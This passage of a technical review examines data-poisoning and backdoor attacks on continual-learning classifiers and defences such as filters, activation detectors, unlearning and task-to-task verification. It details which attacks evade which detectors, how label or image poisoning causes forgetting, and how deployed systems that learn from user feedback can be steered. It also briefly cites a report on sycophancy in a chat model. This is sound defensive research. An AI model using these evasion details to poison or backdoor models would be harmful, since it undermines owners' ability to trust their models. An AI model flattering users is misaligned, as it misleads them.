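Kluss and Bunzel report 4,480 runs, although the experiments they list add up to 4,500. Half are comparison runs without an attack. They tested iCaRL on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ER-ACE and DER only on CIFAR-10. ER-ACE is a form of experience replay that treats new and stored examples differently to reduce the bias toward new classes. They describe DER as adding a new feature extractor for each task and freezing the old ones, so it isn't the replay method with the same abbreviation.

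On MNIST, exchanging labels lowered accuracy on the victim task for every pair of digits, by up to 62 points. Exchanging images lowered it by up to 60 points. The table summarizes the CIFAR-10 results, where the victim task either came right after the poisoned task or was itself poisoned.

| Attack | Data altered | Accuracy on the victim task |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged labels | task before the victim | fell by up to 40% for DER, and strongly for iCaRL and ER-ACE with one exception |
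| Exchanged images | task before the victim | about the same or higher for DER, partly lower for the others |
| Attraction | victim task | near zero |
| Repulsion | victim task | near zero with one exception |
| Attraction | task before the victim | unchanged for DER, slightly lower in five of eight cases for ER-ACE, higher in five of eight for iCaRL |
| Repulsion | task before the victim | lower in four of eight cases for DER, mostly unchanged for the others |

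The results with exchanged labels are the best evidence that one task's data can keep a model from learning another task, because the second task's own data stayed clean. However, the model may not have lost any of its general ability to learn (its plasticity). If iCaRL's store for "9" contains pictures of 2s, the class average it uses to recognize a 9 will be wrong even if the network can still learn new digits well. Testing the model on a third, unrelated task would help show whether it has lost plasticity or only the exchanged labels are blocked.

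The two attacks that altered the victim's own images had the largest effect, but they are ordinary poisoning of the current task. An owner with a few clean test images would immediately notice that accuracy was near zero. The size of the effect is also puzzling. On average, the attacks changed fewer than half of the 5,000 images in a task, whereas Pawlak and colleagues found little damage unless nearly all the images in a class were corrupted. The results may differ because blur and optimized noise are very different, or because tasks with one class are easier to disrupt, but Kluss and Bunzel don't test either explanation.

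When the attacker subtly altered the task before the victim task, the effects were weak and sometimes helpful. With attraction, ER-ACE's accuracy on one victim task rose by more than 20%. With repulsion, accuracy fell by at most about 10%, and average forgetting was below zero, meaning that accuracy improved after later training. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that changing how the tasks relate in the network can reduce forgetting. But repulsion also lowered accuracy on the poisoned task by up to 70%, so the model may have forgotten less because it had barely learned that task.

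These results give limited evidence about timing because the classes always arrived in the order of their labels, so the first MNIST task was always the digit 0 and the last was always 9. Exchanging images worked best when the poisoned task came first and the victim came much later, and the largest drop was for 0 and 9. That could mean that early poison is more effective, that a long gap helps the attacker, or that these two digits are easy to confuse in this way. The ten repetitions of each run used the same order and the same random seed, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Kluss and Bunzel say they didn't have time to test other orders.

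## Detecting a poisoned task and undoing the update

An owner who can't tell in advance which task is poisoned can still make every update reversible. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model, training it on the new task and testing the result for poisoning. If the test finds none, the owner keeps the update. Otherwise, the owner restores the saved model and skips the task.

### Saving the model

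Saving the weights is easy, but training on a task may also change EWC's importance values, a replay learner's store of examples or a generator's parameters. If the owner of a replay learner restores only the weights, the poisoned examples stay in the store and the model trains on them again during the next task.

The owner also has to decide how many copies of the model to keep. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters takes up about 345 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so one copy for each of 20 tasks would need about 7 gigabytes. Keeping only the latest copy takes less space, but it helps only if the owner finds the poison before the next update. If an attacker poisons the sixth task and the owner notices after the tenth, restoring the copy saved after the fifth also erases what the model learned from tasks seven to ten, and the owner may no longer have the data to retrain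 it on those tasks.

### Filtering the data before training

The owner can also look for poison before training on it. Liu and Ditzler tested four filters that remove unusual images:

- The distance filter removes the images farthest from the average of their class.
- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the ordinary images and removes those outside it.
- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly and removes the images that end up alone after only a few splits.
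- The local outlier factor removes images whose surroundings are much emptier than those of their nearest neighbours.

The attacker had poisoned 1% of one task, and each filter could remove between 1% and 5% of the data. The table gives the percentage of the poison that each filter caught at those two limits. On the digits 0 and 1 from Rotation MNIST, the filters compared raw pixels. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they compared the internal features of a network trained on the first task.

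| Filter | Flipped labels, digits | PACOL, digits | Flipped labels, photographs | PACOL, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 58.6 to 98.5 | 1.6 to 7.8 | 32.7 to 57.6 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| One-class SVM | 49.1 to 67.1 | 14.3 to 17.9 | 24.3 to 52.9 | 33.7 to 57.7 |
| Isolation forest | 51.2 to 76.7 | 0.0 to 6.6 | 31.3 to 59.4 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor | 10.7 to 19.2 | 0.1 to 7.5 | 5.3 to 16.5 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
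| Random removal (expected) | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

Against PACOL, three of the four filters did about as well as removing images at random. Flipped labels are easier to catch because a 0 labeled as a 1 lies far from the average 1, whereas a PACOL image still belongs to its class and has changed only slightly.

The one-class SVM did better, especially on CIFAR-10's photographs, where it detected up to 58% of PACOL's images. But PACOL did little harm on that dataset. On digits, where the attack was more effective, the SVM detected at most 18%.

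Filtering also discards genuine data. If a task has 12,000 images and 120 are poisoned, a filter that removes 5% of the images discards 600. The distance filter would remove about 118 poisoned images and 482 genuine ones against flipped digits, and about 9 poisoned images and 591 genuine ones against PACOL.

None of the filters would help much against a supplier who blurs every image in a task, since no image would then stand out.

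### Recovering what a filter removes

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* describes a defence that tries to reuse the images it removes. The learner keeps a pretrained network fixed and adds a small module, called an expert, for each task. The defence splits the images of each class into two clusters. Images that share a trigger should closely resemble each other, so the defence sets aside the more compact cluster as suspicious unless the clusters are similar in size and the class isn't unusually large.

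The new expert first trains on the remaining images. The defence then relabels each suspicious image, using the label from whichever expert is most confident about it. It returns the image to training only if the image's gradient under that label points in nearly the same direction as a typical gradient for the class.

In a test on CIFAR-100, the attacker added a white square as a trigger to 5% of the training images and changed their labels. The trigger worked on 27.5% of test images without the defence and on 0.08% with it. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 90% without the defence and 91% with it. These averages over three runs compare versions of the same learner, so they are better evidence than the paper's comparisons with other methods, where the defended learner trained for six passes through each task and the others for one.

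The benefit of the recovery step is less clear. In one set of tests, accuracy on ordinary images was 55.7% with filtering alone, 61.8% after extra training on the images the filter kept, and 90.7% once the learner also used relabelled images. In another set of tests with the same data and attack, the learner reached 91.4% without relabelling. The paper reports the two sets of results separately and doesn't explain the difference.

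The defence relies on poisoned images forming a cluster within their class. It would probably miss a class in which the attacker has blurred every image, because it would have no sharp images of that class to compare them with. The paper also does not establish how well the defence works against attackers who design their images to avoid detection.

### Testing the updated model on trusted examples

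Accuracy on held-out images from the new task may not reveal an attack, because those images come from the same poisoned data. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred half the classes of one CIFAR-100 task, the accuracy of a model trained with learning without forgetting (LwF) fell from 78.9% to 52.2% on genuine images of that task, but its accuracy on the held-out images still looked reasonable.

To measure forgetting, the owner needs examples from the earlier tasks. A small trusted test set for each task would provide them, if the owner collects it from a source the attacker can't influence and never trains the model on it.

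On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the earlier tasks right after the poisoned task was 39.8% with clean training, 32.5% when the attacker had blurred half the classes and 21.2% when the attacker had blurred all of them. An owner with test sets for the earlier tasks could measure such a drop. They wouldn't have the clean run as a baseline, but could use the ordinary forgetting after previous tasks instead.

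This check would have missed another version of the attack, because test sets for old tasks can't measure harm to tasks the model hasn't learned yet. When the attacker spread five kinds of corruption over half the classes, accuracy on the earlier tasks stayed at 39.8%, but accuracy on the later tasks ended 6.7 points lower than after clean training.

Small test sets also give noisy results. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

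$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 87% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A 15-point loss on one task, such as PACOL caused on Split MNIST, would be obvious, but a 5-point loss could be chance. With 400 images, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Testing many tasks also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

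Twenty test sets of 400 CIFAR-sized images take up about 25 megabytes uncompressed, much less than one saved copy of the vision transformer. Privacy can be a harder problem than storage. A hospital that must delete patients' scans after training can't keep 400 of them as a test set, although it might be able to use public scans or ones from patients who have agreed.

An owner who can keep old examples could also replay them, which largely protected the other tasks in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments. But the owner needs separate examples for replay and testing, because once the model trains on an example, its accuracy on that example no longer measures how well it remembers the rest of the task.

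Even a large trusted test set won't expose a backdoor. The persistent backdoors of Guo and colleagues also evaded two existing defences, SentiNet and I-BAU.

### Comparing activations before and after a task

Pawlak and colleagues' own detector doesn't need any old data. It measures how much training on a task changes the network's activations, the signals that pass through its layers. The owner runs the task's images through the model before and after training and averages the activations in each layer. If $\bar a_\ell$ is the average for layer $\ell$ and the network has $L$ layers, the calculation amounts to

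$$v_\ell=\lVert \bar a_\ell^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_\ell^{\,\text{before}}\rVert_2,\qquad c_\ell=v_1+\dots+v_\ell,\qquad \tan\beta=\frac{c_L-c_1}{L-1}.$$

The running total $c_\ell$ grows as the calculation includes more layers, and the angle $\beta$ measures how steeply it grows. The fraction is the average change per layer, excluding the first layer.

To set a threshold, the owner takes an early task known to be clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds and records the angle each time. The simplest threshold is the largest of these angles. The detector reports any later task with a larger angle as poisoned. If an attacker has in fact poisoned the early task, the threshold will probably be too high.

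With this threshold, the detector caught 80% of poisoned tasks when the attacker blurred every class and 60% when the attacker blurred half the classes. Pawlak and colleagues report total accuracies of 92.3% and 86.2%, and write that 8% of the test tasks were poisoned. If so, a detector that called every task clean would be 92% accurate, which makes these results look poor.

But those numbers are inconsistent. The paper's appendix reports that the detector judged 97.8% of clean tasks correctly. With 8% of tasks poisoned, its total accuracy would be 96.4% for the first attack and 94.8% for the second. The reported totals of 92.3% and 86.2% instead match a test with 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones (31% poisoned), where the detector judged 44 of the clean tasks correctly, plus 16 of the poisoned ones for the first attack and 12 for the second.

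The next table applies the detection rates to 1,000 tasks, 80 of them poisoned. It includes two lower thresholds that Pawlak and colleagues tried, based on percentiles of the angles from the clean task.

| Threshold | Caught, all classes blurred | Caught, half the classes blurred | Clean tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 64 | 48 | 20 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 56 | 20 |
| 75th percentile | 76 | 64 | 184 |
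| Accept every task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a threshold. The 75th percentile would score 80% or 81%, well below the 92% for accepting every task, but it catches the most attacks. The choice depends on whether keeping a poisoned task does more harm than rejecting a clean one. If poisoned tasks are rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false. With 10 poisoned tasks in 1,000, the highest threshold would catch 6 to 8 of them and reject 22 clean tasks.

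The figure of 20 false alarms is very uncertain because it rests on one error in 45 clean tasks. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%, which would mean about 110 false alarms per 1,000 tasks. Each clean task also contained ten classes from CIFAR-100, like the task used to set the threshold. A clean task with very different images might change the activations as much as a poisoned one.

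The detector's results cover only crude corruption of at least half the classes. An attack such as PACOL, which alters a small share of the images, might change the average activations very little. Hu and Duan propose another way to find poisoned tasks, by checking tasks against each other.

### Restoring the model or unlearning the task

If the owner finds the poison before the next update, restoring the saved model undoes all the damage from that task. It also removes anything useful the model learned from the task, so the owner loses a legitimate update if the alarm is false. The owner could keep using the old model while someone inspects the data or compares it with images from another supplier, instead of automatically rejecting the task.

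When the owner finds the poison several tasks later, restoring an old copy may erase too much of what the model has learned since. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected training examples without retraining the whole model. To unlearn poison, the owner usually has to know which examples are bad. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces them from as little as one test example that the model gets wrong because of the attack, then retrains without them. But this requires the original training data, which a continual learner may have discarded.

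Unlearning often fails when the owner finds only some of the poison. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get much worse when the owner has identified less than 80% of the bad examples. In Liu and Ditzler's tests on digits, the distance filter caught more than 80% of the examples with flipped labels only when it could remove at least 3% of the data. For PACOL, it always caught well under 80% of the poisoned examples.

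Unlearning may fail even when the model's owner knows exactly which examples are poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on a CIFAR-10 classifier when the owner had identified every mislabelled image. With 5,000 such images, one method damaged the model's accuracy, while two others preserved it but left the poison's influence in place. These tests used ordinary training, where unlearning should be easier than in a continual learner.

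In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) found two further problems with applying standard unlearning methods to learners that store old examples. Removing one task lowered accuracy on others, and the model partly recovered removed tasks when it learned similar ones. On CIFAR-100, one method left the model with 45% accuracy on the tasks it was supposed to have forgotten, compared with 10% for random guessing.

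Their own method, UnCLe, removes a whole task without using any data. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates a separate set of classifier weights for each task from a short code $e_t$. To remove task $f$, UnCLe trains the hypernetwork $H$, with parameters $\phi$, to produce random noise for that task's code:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\gamma\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert H(e_f;\phi)-z_i\rVert_2^2+L_{\text{reg}}.$$

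The $z_i$ are samples of random noise, $\gamma$ controls the strength of the unlearning, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalizes changes to the weights for all other tasks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the removed tasks fell to 10% and stayed there, while the remaining tasks averaged 63%.

Adhikari and colleagues tested UnCLe on clean tasks, and it may not repair the forgetting that a poisoned task has caused. The penalty $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the other tasks' weights as they were when unlearning began, so it also preserves any damage the poison had already done to them.

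UnCLe also can't remove part of a task. *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning* (2025) describes a method that can remove single examples or classes from learners built on pretrained models. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (2025) describes another that uses a stored sample of old data, so the owner would have to be sure that the sample is clean.

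Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, aim for the result that a poisoning victim would want, the model that would exist if the learner had skipped the bad task but learned all the others. Let $w$ be the repaired model and $w'$ the model from retraining without that task, both with random noise added to their parameters. Their guarantee requires that, for every set $O$ of possible models,

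$$\Pr(w\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(w'\in O)+\delta,$$

and that the same holds with $w$ and $w'$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, an observer can hardly tell the two apart.

This guarantee comes from privacy research, where it is enough to hide whether the model ever used the data. It doesn't ensure that the repaired model works well, because enough noise can make two very different models look alike. The simplest of Hu and colleagues' methods adds noise to the current model without correcting it first. It needs almost no extra storage, but it can greatly reduce accuracy, especially when the task to be removed is recent. A second method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the retrained model. It loses less accuracy, but the owner has to store more information as the model learns, starting before the attack.

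## What a defence can and cannot guarantee

A defence that stops every published attack may still fail against a new one. A guarantee covers all attacks within stated limits, including those not yet invented. Hu and Duan worked out when a learner that relies on a penalty can and can't have such a guarantee against poisoning.

### A game over the penalty

They treat poisoning as a game with one round for each task. The attacker alters the task's data and the defender chooses a penalty matrix $H_t$. The learner then moves from its previous parameters $w_{t-1}$ to the parameters $w$ that minimize

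$$\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{z\in D_t}\ell(w,z)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^{\top}H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}),$$

where $D_t$ holds the task's $n_t$ examples, altered or not, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The matrix determines how much it costs to move in each direction. A diagonal matrix gives a penalty like EWC's.

In this zero-sum game, the attacker tries to raise the excess risk and the defender tries to lower it. The excess risk is the model's total expected loss on genuine data from all the tasks so far, minus the lowest total that any single model could reach. Hu and Duan consider an attack defensible if the excess risk provably falls to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows.

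The results depend on how many tasks the attacker poisons, whether the budget $M$ for altering each task is bounded (grows more slowly than $T$) or unbounded, and whether the alterations shift the data consistently or only add noise.

| Poisoned tasks | Budget | Alteration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share (frequent) | bounded | shift | no guarantee |
| A constant share (frequent) | unbounded | shift or noise | no guarantee |
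| A fixed number (infrequent) | unbounded | shift or noise | risk falls to zero if the learner compares neighbouring tasks |
| A constant share (frequent) | bounded | noise | risk falls to zero, and a better penalty can speed this up |

These categories describe what happens as the sequence gets longer, so a single experiment can fit more than one. An attacker who has poisoned 10 of 100 tasks counts as infrequent if they stop there and frequent if they keep poisoning one task in ten. For ordinary images, pixel values have a fixed range, so the budget is always bounded when tasks have a fixed size. The first row is therefore the more serious limit in practice.

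### Why a steady shift defeats any penalty

Hu and Duan prove that, for some problems, no regularization-based method can guarantee convergence if the attacker poisons a constant share of tasks with shifts or unbounded noise. This is true even when all the clean tasks have the same distribution.

The proof uses a model with one parameter, whose correct value is $w^*$. Each task supplies one observation, equal to $w^*$ plus random noise, and the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every observation. The penalty decides what fraction $c_t$ of the old parameter value the learner keeps. After $T$ tasks, the average error is

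$$\Delta+c_1c_2\cdots c_T\,(w_0-w^*-\Delta),$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value. If the product of the fractions doesn't shrink to zero, the learner never fully corrects its starting error, even on clean data. If the product does shrink to zero, the average error approaches $\Delta$. Suppose that the correct value is 2 and the attacker adds 1. A learner that can learn at all will settle at 3.

The poisoned observations look exactly like clean ones from a problem whose correct value is 3, so no learner in this example could tell them apart without trusted data from elsewhere, even if it replayed old data. In practice, a hospital's scans might become brighter because of a new scanner or because someone has altered the files. A learner that ignores the change will do badly on the new scanner's images, but an attacker can steer a learner that adapts to it.

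The theorem doesn't imply that the damage must be large. In the proof, the attacker poisons every task. If the attacker poisons only 10% of them and the penalty gives all tasks equal weight, the same model settles at 2.1 instead of 3. Some error remains, but the owner might be able to tolerate it.

Noise that averages to zero does lasting harm only if it keeps growing. Averaging $T$ observations divides the variance of their noise by $T$. With a variance of 100, the squared error is about 1 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 10,000. To keep the error at 1, the attacker would have to raise the variance to 10,000.

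Keeping all the data would not remove the limit, though it could make it much less important. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied a learner that has every supplier's data set at once. Each set has $m$ examples, and an attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the sets. For some problems, any learner has at least a 1 in 20 chance of an error rate above

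$$\frac{\alpha}{8m},$$

no matter how many data sets it receives. When the attacker controls 10% of the sets and each has 500 examples, this is only 0.0025%. If the learner merges the data and ignores who supplied what, the corresponding figure is $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$, or about 1.4%. These are lower limits, so real errors could be higher, but they show the value of recording where data came from.

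Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks as each data set grows, if the attacker controls fewer than half of the data sets. Their method uses a data set if it closely resembles at least half of the others. A continual learner that has discarded its old data can't make that comparison, but it can still compare one task with the next.

### Comparing each task with the one before

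Hu and Duan's defence against infrequent attacks is called task-to-task verification. A clean task can also cause an unusually large update if it corrects damage from earlier poison, so a large update is not always a sign of poison.

Suppose a model has one parameter, whose correct value is 0. Each task moves the parameter halfway to the value that best fits that task's data. For a poisoned task, that value is 4.

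| Situation | Best values for the two tasks | Model's path | Size of second update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from earlier poison, then two clean tasks | 0, 0 | 8 → 4 → 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second task poisoned | 0, 4 | 0 → 0 → 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First task poisoned | 4, 0 | 0 → 2 → 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Both tasks poisoned in the same way | 4, 4 | 0 → 2 → 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second update has the same size in the first two rows, although only the second row contains a newly poisoned task. The score distinguishes them. It doubles the second update, subtracts the first and ignores the sign, which gives the difference between the two tasks' best values and cancels out the model's starting point. For a model with many parameters, let $u_t$ be the change in the parameters during task $t$. The score is then

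$$d_t=\lVert P_t\,u_t-Q_t\,u_{t-1}\rVert,$$

with the matrices $P_t$ and $Q_t$ chosen so that the starting point $w_{t-2}$ cancels in the same way. The comparison covers only the directions about which both tasks carry information.

The second and third rows have the same score, so a high score shows that the tasks disagree but not which one is poisoned. The defence therefore discards both updates and returns to $w_{t-2}$, which loses a clean task whenever only one was poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues' detector needs one task known to be clean to set its threshold, whereas this defence can set its threshold from the scores of recent tasks.

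The last row shows a weakness. If three tasks in a row have the same shift, the defence rejects the first because it differs from the clean task before it, then keeps the second and third because they match. Hu and Duan's proof limits the harm from an undetected attack on one task, but it doesn't cover a matching shift in the next task. This gap matters mainly for the very large alterations that the guarantee is supposed to cover, since a modest shift in two tasks would have little effect among thousands. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't see the next task's inputs, which may be false if one supplier provides the data for both tasks.

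Under the proof's assumptions, the final excess risk is of the order

$$\frac{K^2}{\varepsilon T},$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the sequence. The order shows only how the risk scales, because the actual value also depends on the data and the noise. The next table sets $\varepsilon$ to 5%. Its last column compares the detection threshold used in the proof with the typical (root-mean-square) score of two clean tasks.

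| Poisoned tasks | All tasks | $K^2/(\varepsilon T)$ | Threshold, as a multiple of a typical clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 45 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 141 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 447 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 141 |

Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples the bound, and the learner then needs four times as many tasks to bring it back down. If the attacker keeps poisoning a tenth of all tasks, the bound grows with the number of tasks and soon becomes useless.

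The thresholds are so high because the proof allows for almost any kind of random noise. Hu and Duan show that a much lower threshold is enough if extreme noise is rare. In their experiments, the detector instead raised an alarm when a score reached 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. This rule is more sensitive, but the 5% limit on false alarms doesn't apply to it.

The full method also needs a lot of storage. For a network with a million parameters, the matrices would contain about three trillion numbers, or 12 terabytes at four bytes each. A simpler version stores only the diagonal of each matrix, which takes up little space but ignores interactions between parameters.

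### Strengthening the penalty where noise does most harm

A defence that rejects poisoned tasks would leave the model with almost nothing to learn from when most tasks contain some poison. Hu and Duan accept every task and adjust the penalty when noise is frequent but bounded.

They start from a penalty similar to EWC's, taken from *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It resists change more strongly in directions that earlier tasks gave more information about. For linear regression on clean tasks that share one solution, Zhao and colleagues prove that this penalty does about as well as training on all the data at once. A penalty with the same strength in every direction can do arbitrarily worse.

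Under attack, the directions with the least information are the most vulnerable, because a small change in the labels can move the parameters a long way. Let $g_j$ be the amount of information the new task has about direction $j$, and let $s_j$ be the fraction of the distance to the new task's solution that the learner moves in that direction. Noise aimed at direction $j$ adds a squared error of

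$$\frac{M s_j^2}{g_j}.$$

Suppose the budget $M$ is 1 and two directions have information 4 and 0.25. If the learner moves halfway in both, noise adds 0.0625 in the first direction or 1 in the second, so the attacker will choose the second. If the learner instead moves 80% of the way in the first and 20% in the second, noise adds 0.16 in either. This reduces the most harm the attacker can do from 1 to 0.16, but the learner corrects genuine errors in the second direction more slowly.

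Hu and Duan's penalty optimally balances these effects for each task. It equalizes the possible harm across the most vulnerable directions, which they call the protected set, and in the other directions it is the same as it would be without an attack.

With either penalty, the proven limit on the error falls in proportion to $1/T$, so the new penalty can only lower that limit by a constant factor. The comparison also covers only the special case where the protected set stays the same and the remaining error eventually splits among the set's directions in fixed proportions. If nearly all of that error ends up in the most vulnerable direction, the advantage disappears.

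### Rare and frequent attacks in experiments

Hu and Duan split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each into 100 tasks of 500 images. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for CIFAR-10, and only one linear layer on top of a frozen vision transformer for CIFAR-100. In the test of rare attacks, the attacker poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random.

Task-to-task verification detected every attack on both data sets. On CIFAR-100, it kept accuracy close to that of an unattacked learner, while EWC and iCaRL without the defence improved more slowly. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable when the poison arrived, but the detection score rose sharply, so an owner watching only accuracy could have missed the attack.

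The test was easy for the defence. Every task was a random sample from the same data set, so clean tasks differed only by chance. In ordinary continual learning, one task might contain vehicles and the next animals, and the score could rise without any attack. The experiments therefore don't show how often the defence would reject legitimate tasks. The chance of three poisoned tasks in a row was also only about 7%, so the weakness described above probably didn't arise.

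The CIFAR-100 attack was also very crude. It added 10 to each of the 768 features that the transformer produced for every image in a poisoned task. The squared changes add up to about 38 million per task, compared with a budget of 2,000 in the test of frequent attacks. Someone who supplies only images can't edit those features and would have to find images that produce the altered values.

In the frequent-attack test, the attacker could add noise to every CIFAR-100 task, aimed at the directions where it would do the most harm. Under this attack, the adjusted penalty gave higher accuracy and faster learning than EWC. It also reduced the error faster than the EWC-like penalty in 500 simulations of a small linear problem.

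iCaRL did better than EWC under the rare attacks but much worse under the frequent ones. Hu and Duan explain that clean stored examples stop the model from drifting too far when only a few tasks are poisoned. Under frequent attacks, they argue, iCaRL suffers because it has no penalty to limit the effect of carefully aimed noise.

Contaminated memory could also explain the reversal. The learner updates its stored examples after each task, so if every task is poisoned, those examples may be too. The attacks also differed in kind as well as frequency, since the rare ones were large shifts and the frequent ones were noise. And the version of iCaRL they describe trains on new and stored images together, whereas the original also penalizes changes in the network's outputs for old classes. A learner with both clean stored examples and a penalty might do better than either method in both tests, but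 they didn't try one.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs that the risk falls to zero cover linear regression, in which the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Large networks can behave almost linearly if their parameters barely move during training, and a linear layer trained on top of a frozen network also comes close to meeting this assumption. A network trained from scratch does not, so the CIFAR-10 results are evidence that the detector can work on such networks but don't guarantee that it will.

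These proofs assume that the attacker changes only the labels. Most of the attacks that cause forgetting with correct labels, including PACOL and BrainWash, alter the inputs instead. Altered inputs would also distort the information estimates that both defences use, so an attacker could interfere with the detection score as well as the model. The CIFAR-100 experiment altered inputs, but only with the crude shift described above.

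The most restrictive assumption is that all tasks share one correct solution, in which case learning a new task needn't damage old knowledge. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with the best penalty, the expected error then never rises as clean tasks arrive. They expect similar results, with some extra error, when the tasks' solutions are close together. They warn that continual learning may not work at all when the solutions are far apart.

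These assumptions weaken the positive results much more than the negative one. One simple counterexample rules out a guarantee for every problem in a broader class, so the impossibility theorem also applies to learners with larger networks and more varied tasks. A proof of safety for linear regression doesn't automatically extend to those learners.

Hu and Duan also analyse overall error rather than error on one chosen task. If all tasks share a solution, a model that converges to it will do well on each task. Otherwise, the average loss can be small while the loss on one task is large, as happened when PACOL attacked Split MNIST. Excess risk also measures performance only on ordinary inputs, so a backdoor could leave it unchanged.

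### Guarantees for one task or a fixed share of poison

An owner who mainly wants to protect one ability needs a different kind of guarantee. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a way to certify that an update preserves a model's performance on a specified task. The method computes a region of parameter settings, called a local invariant domain, where the model provably meets the required performance. The guarantee is about the parameters, so it should hold even if the new data are poisoned, as long as the update stays inside the region.

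Such a guarantee protects stability but reduces plasticity. If poisoned data pull the model out of the safe region, the owner can block the move, but the model may then fail to learn the new task. The owner needs trustworthy examples of the old task to compute the region. A certificate based on ordinary examples doesn't cover images with a trigger. The method gave useful guarantees in tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and content moderation, and it can certify several tasks in succession.

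If an attacker keeps poisoning a constant share of the data, the owner can still try to limit the damage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the long-run loss when each new example has a fixed chance of being poisoned and the attacker can watch the model and adapt after every update. For example, a learner might track an average by taking a small step toward each new value. If 5% of the values are poisoned and lie 10 above the true average, the estimate settles about 0.5 too high, so the error persists but stays limited.

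Bose and colleagues tested linear classifiers on pairs of image classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Every attack they simulated did less damage than their calculated limit. The limit also helped them choose the learning rate and penalty strength, since poor choices made the classifier much more vulnerable. So far, their calculations work for averages and linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

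## Judging the risk in systems that learn from their users

A product that learns from its users trains on whatever they send, accept, reject or rate, and its data rarely arrives as separate tasks from known suppliers. An attacker may therefore need only an ordinary account. The harm an attacker can do through that account depends on how the system turns user activity into training data and on what the developer checks before releasing a new version.

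### How deployed systems update

In periodic retraining, the owner collects what the system has processed and trains on it later. Malware detectors need this because new malicious programs keep appearing. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an automatic rule labels each incoming file as harmless or malicious, or rejects it, and the labelled files join the training set. An attacker can build a similar detector from public data, alter malicious files until that detector labels them harmless, and submit them. If the owner's rule also labels them harmless, they enter the training set with the wrong label, which has the same effect as if the attacker had flipped the labels.

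Other developers train on users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. Each update included reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely, and in one update users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes supplied part of the reward.

The makers of the coding tool Cursor updated their models much more often. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes only 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that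 Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding jobs, got a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates that post to March 2026. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source framework that other developers can use to build the same kind of training loop.

User data changes a model fastest in test-time adaptation, where the model adjusts itself to each batch of inputs as it answers them. It has no correct labels to learn from, and nobody reviews the new version before it is in use.

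| Update route | Who can influence the data | Time between updates | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on logs | anyone whose files or messages enter the log | set by the owner | automatic labelling, tests on held-out data |
| User ratings (GPT-4o) | anyone who can vote | a few months | automated tests, trials by staff, safety tests, a trial with a few users |
| Accepted and rejected outputs (Composer) | anyone whose reactions count | about five hours | automated tests for regressions |
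| Test-time adaptation | anyone who can submit an input | one batch | none |

### How rejections can switch off a skill

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain Tab's training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

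so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

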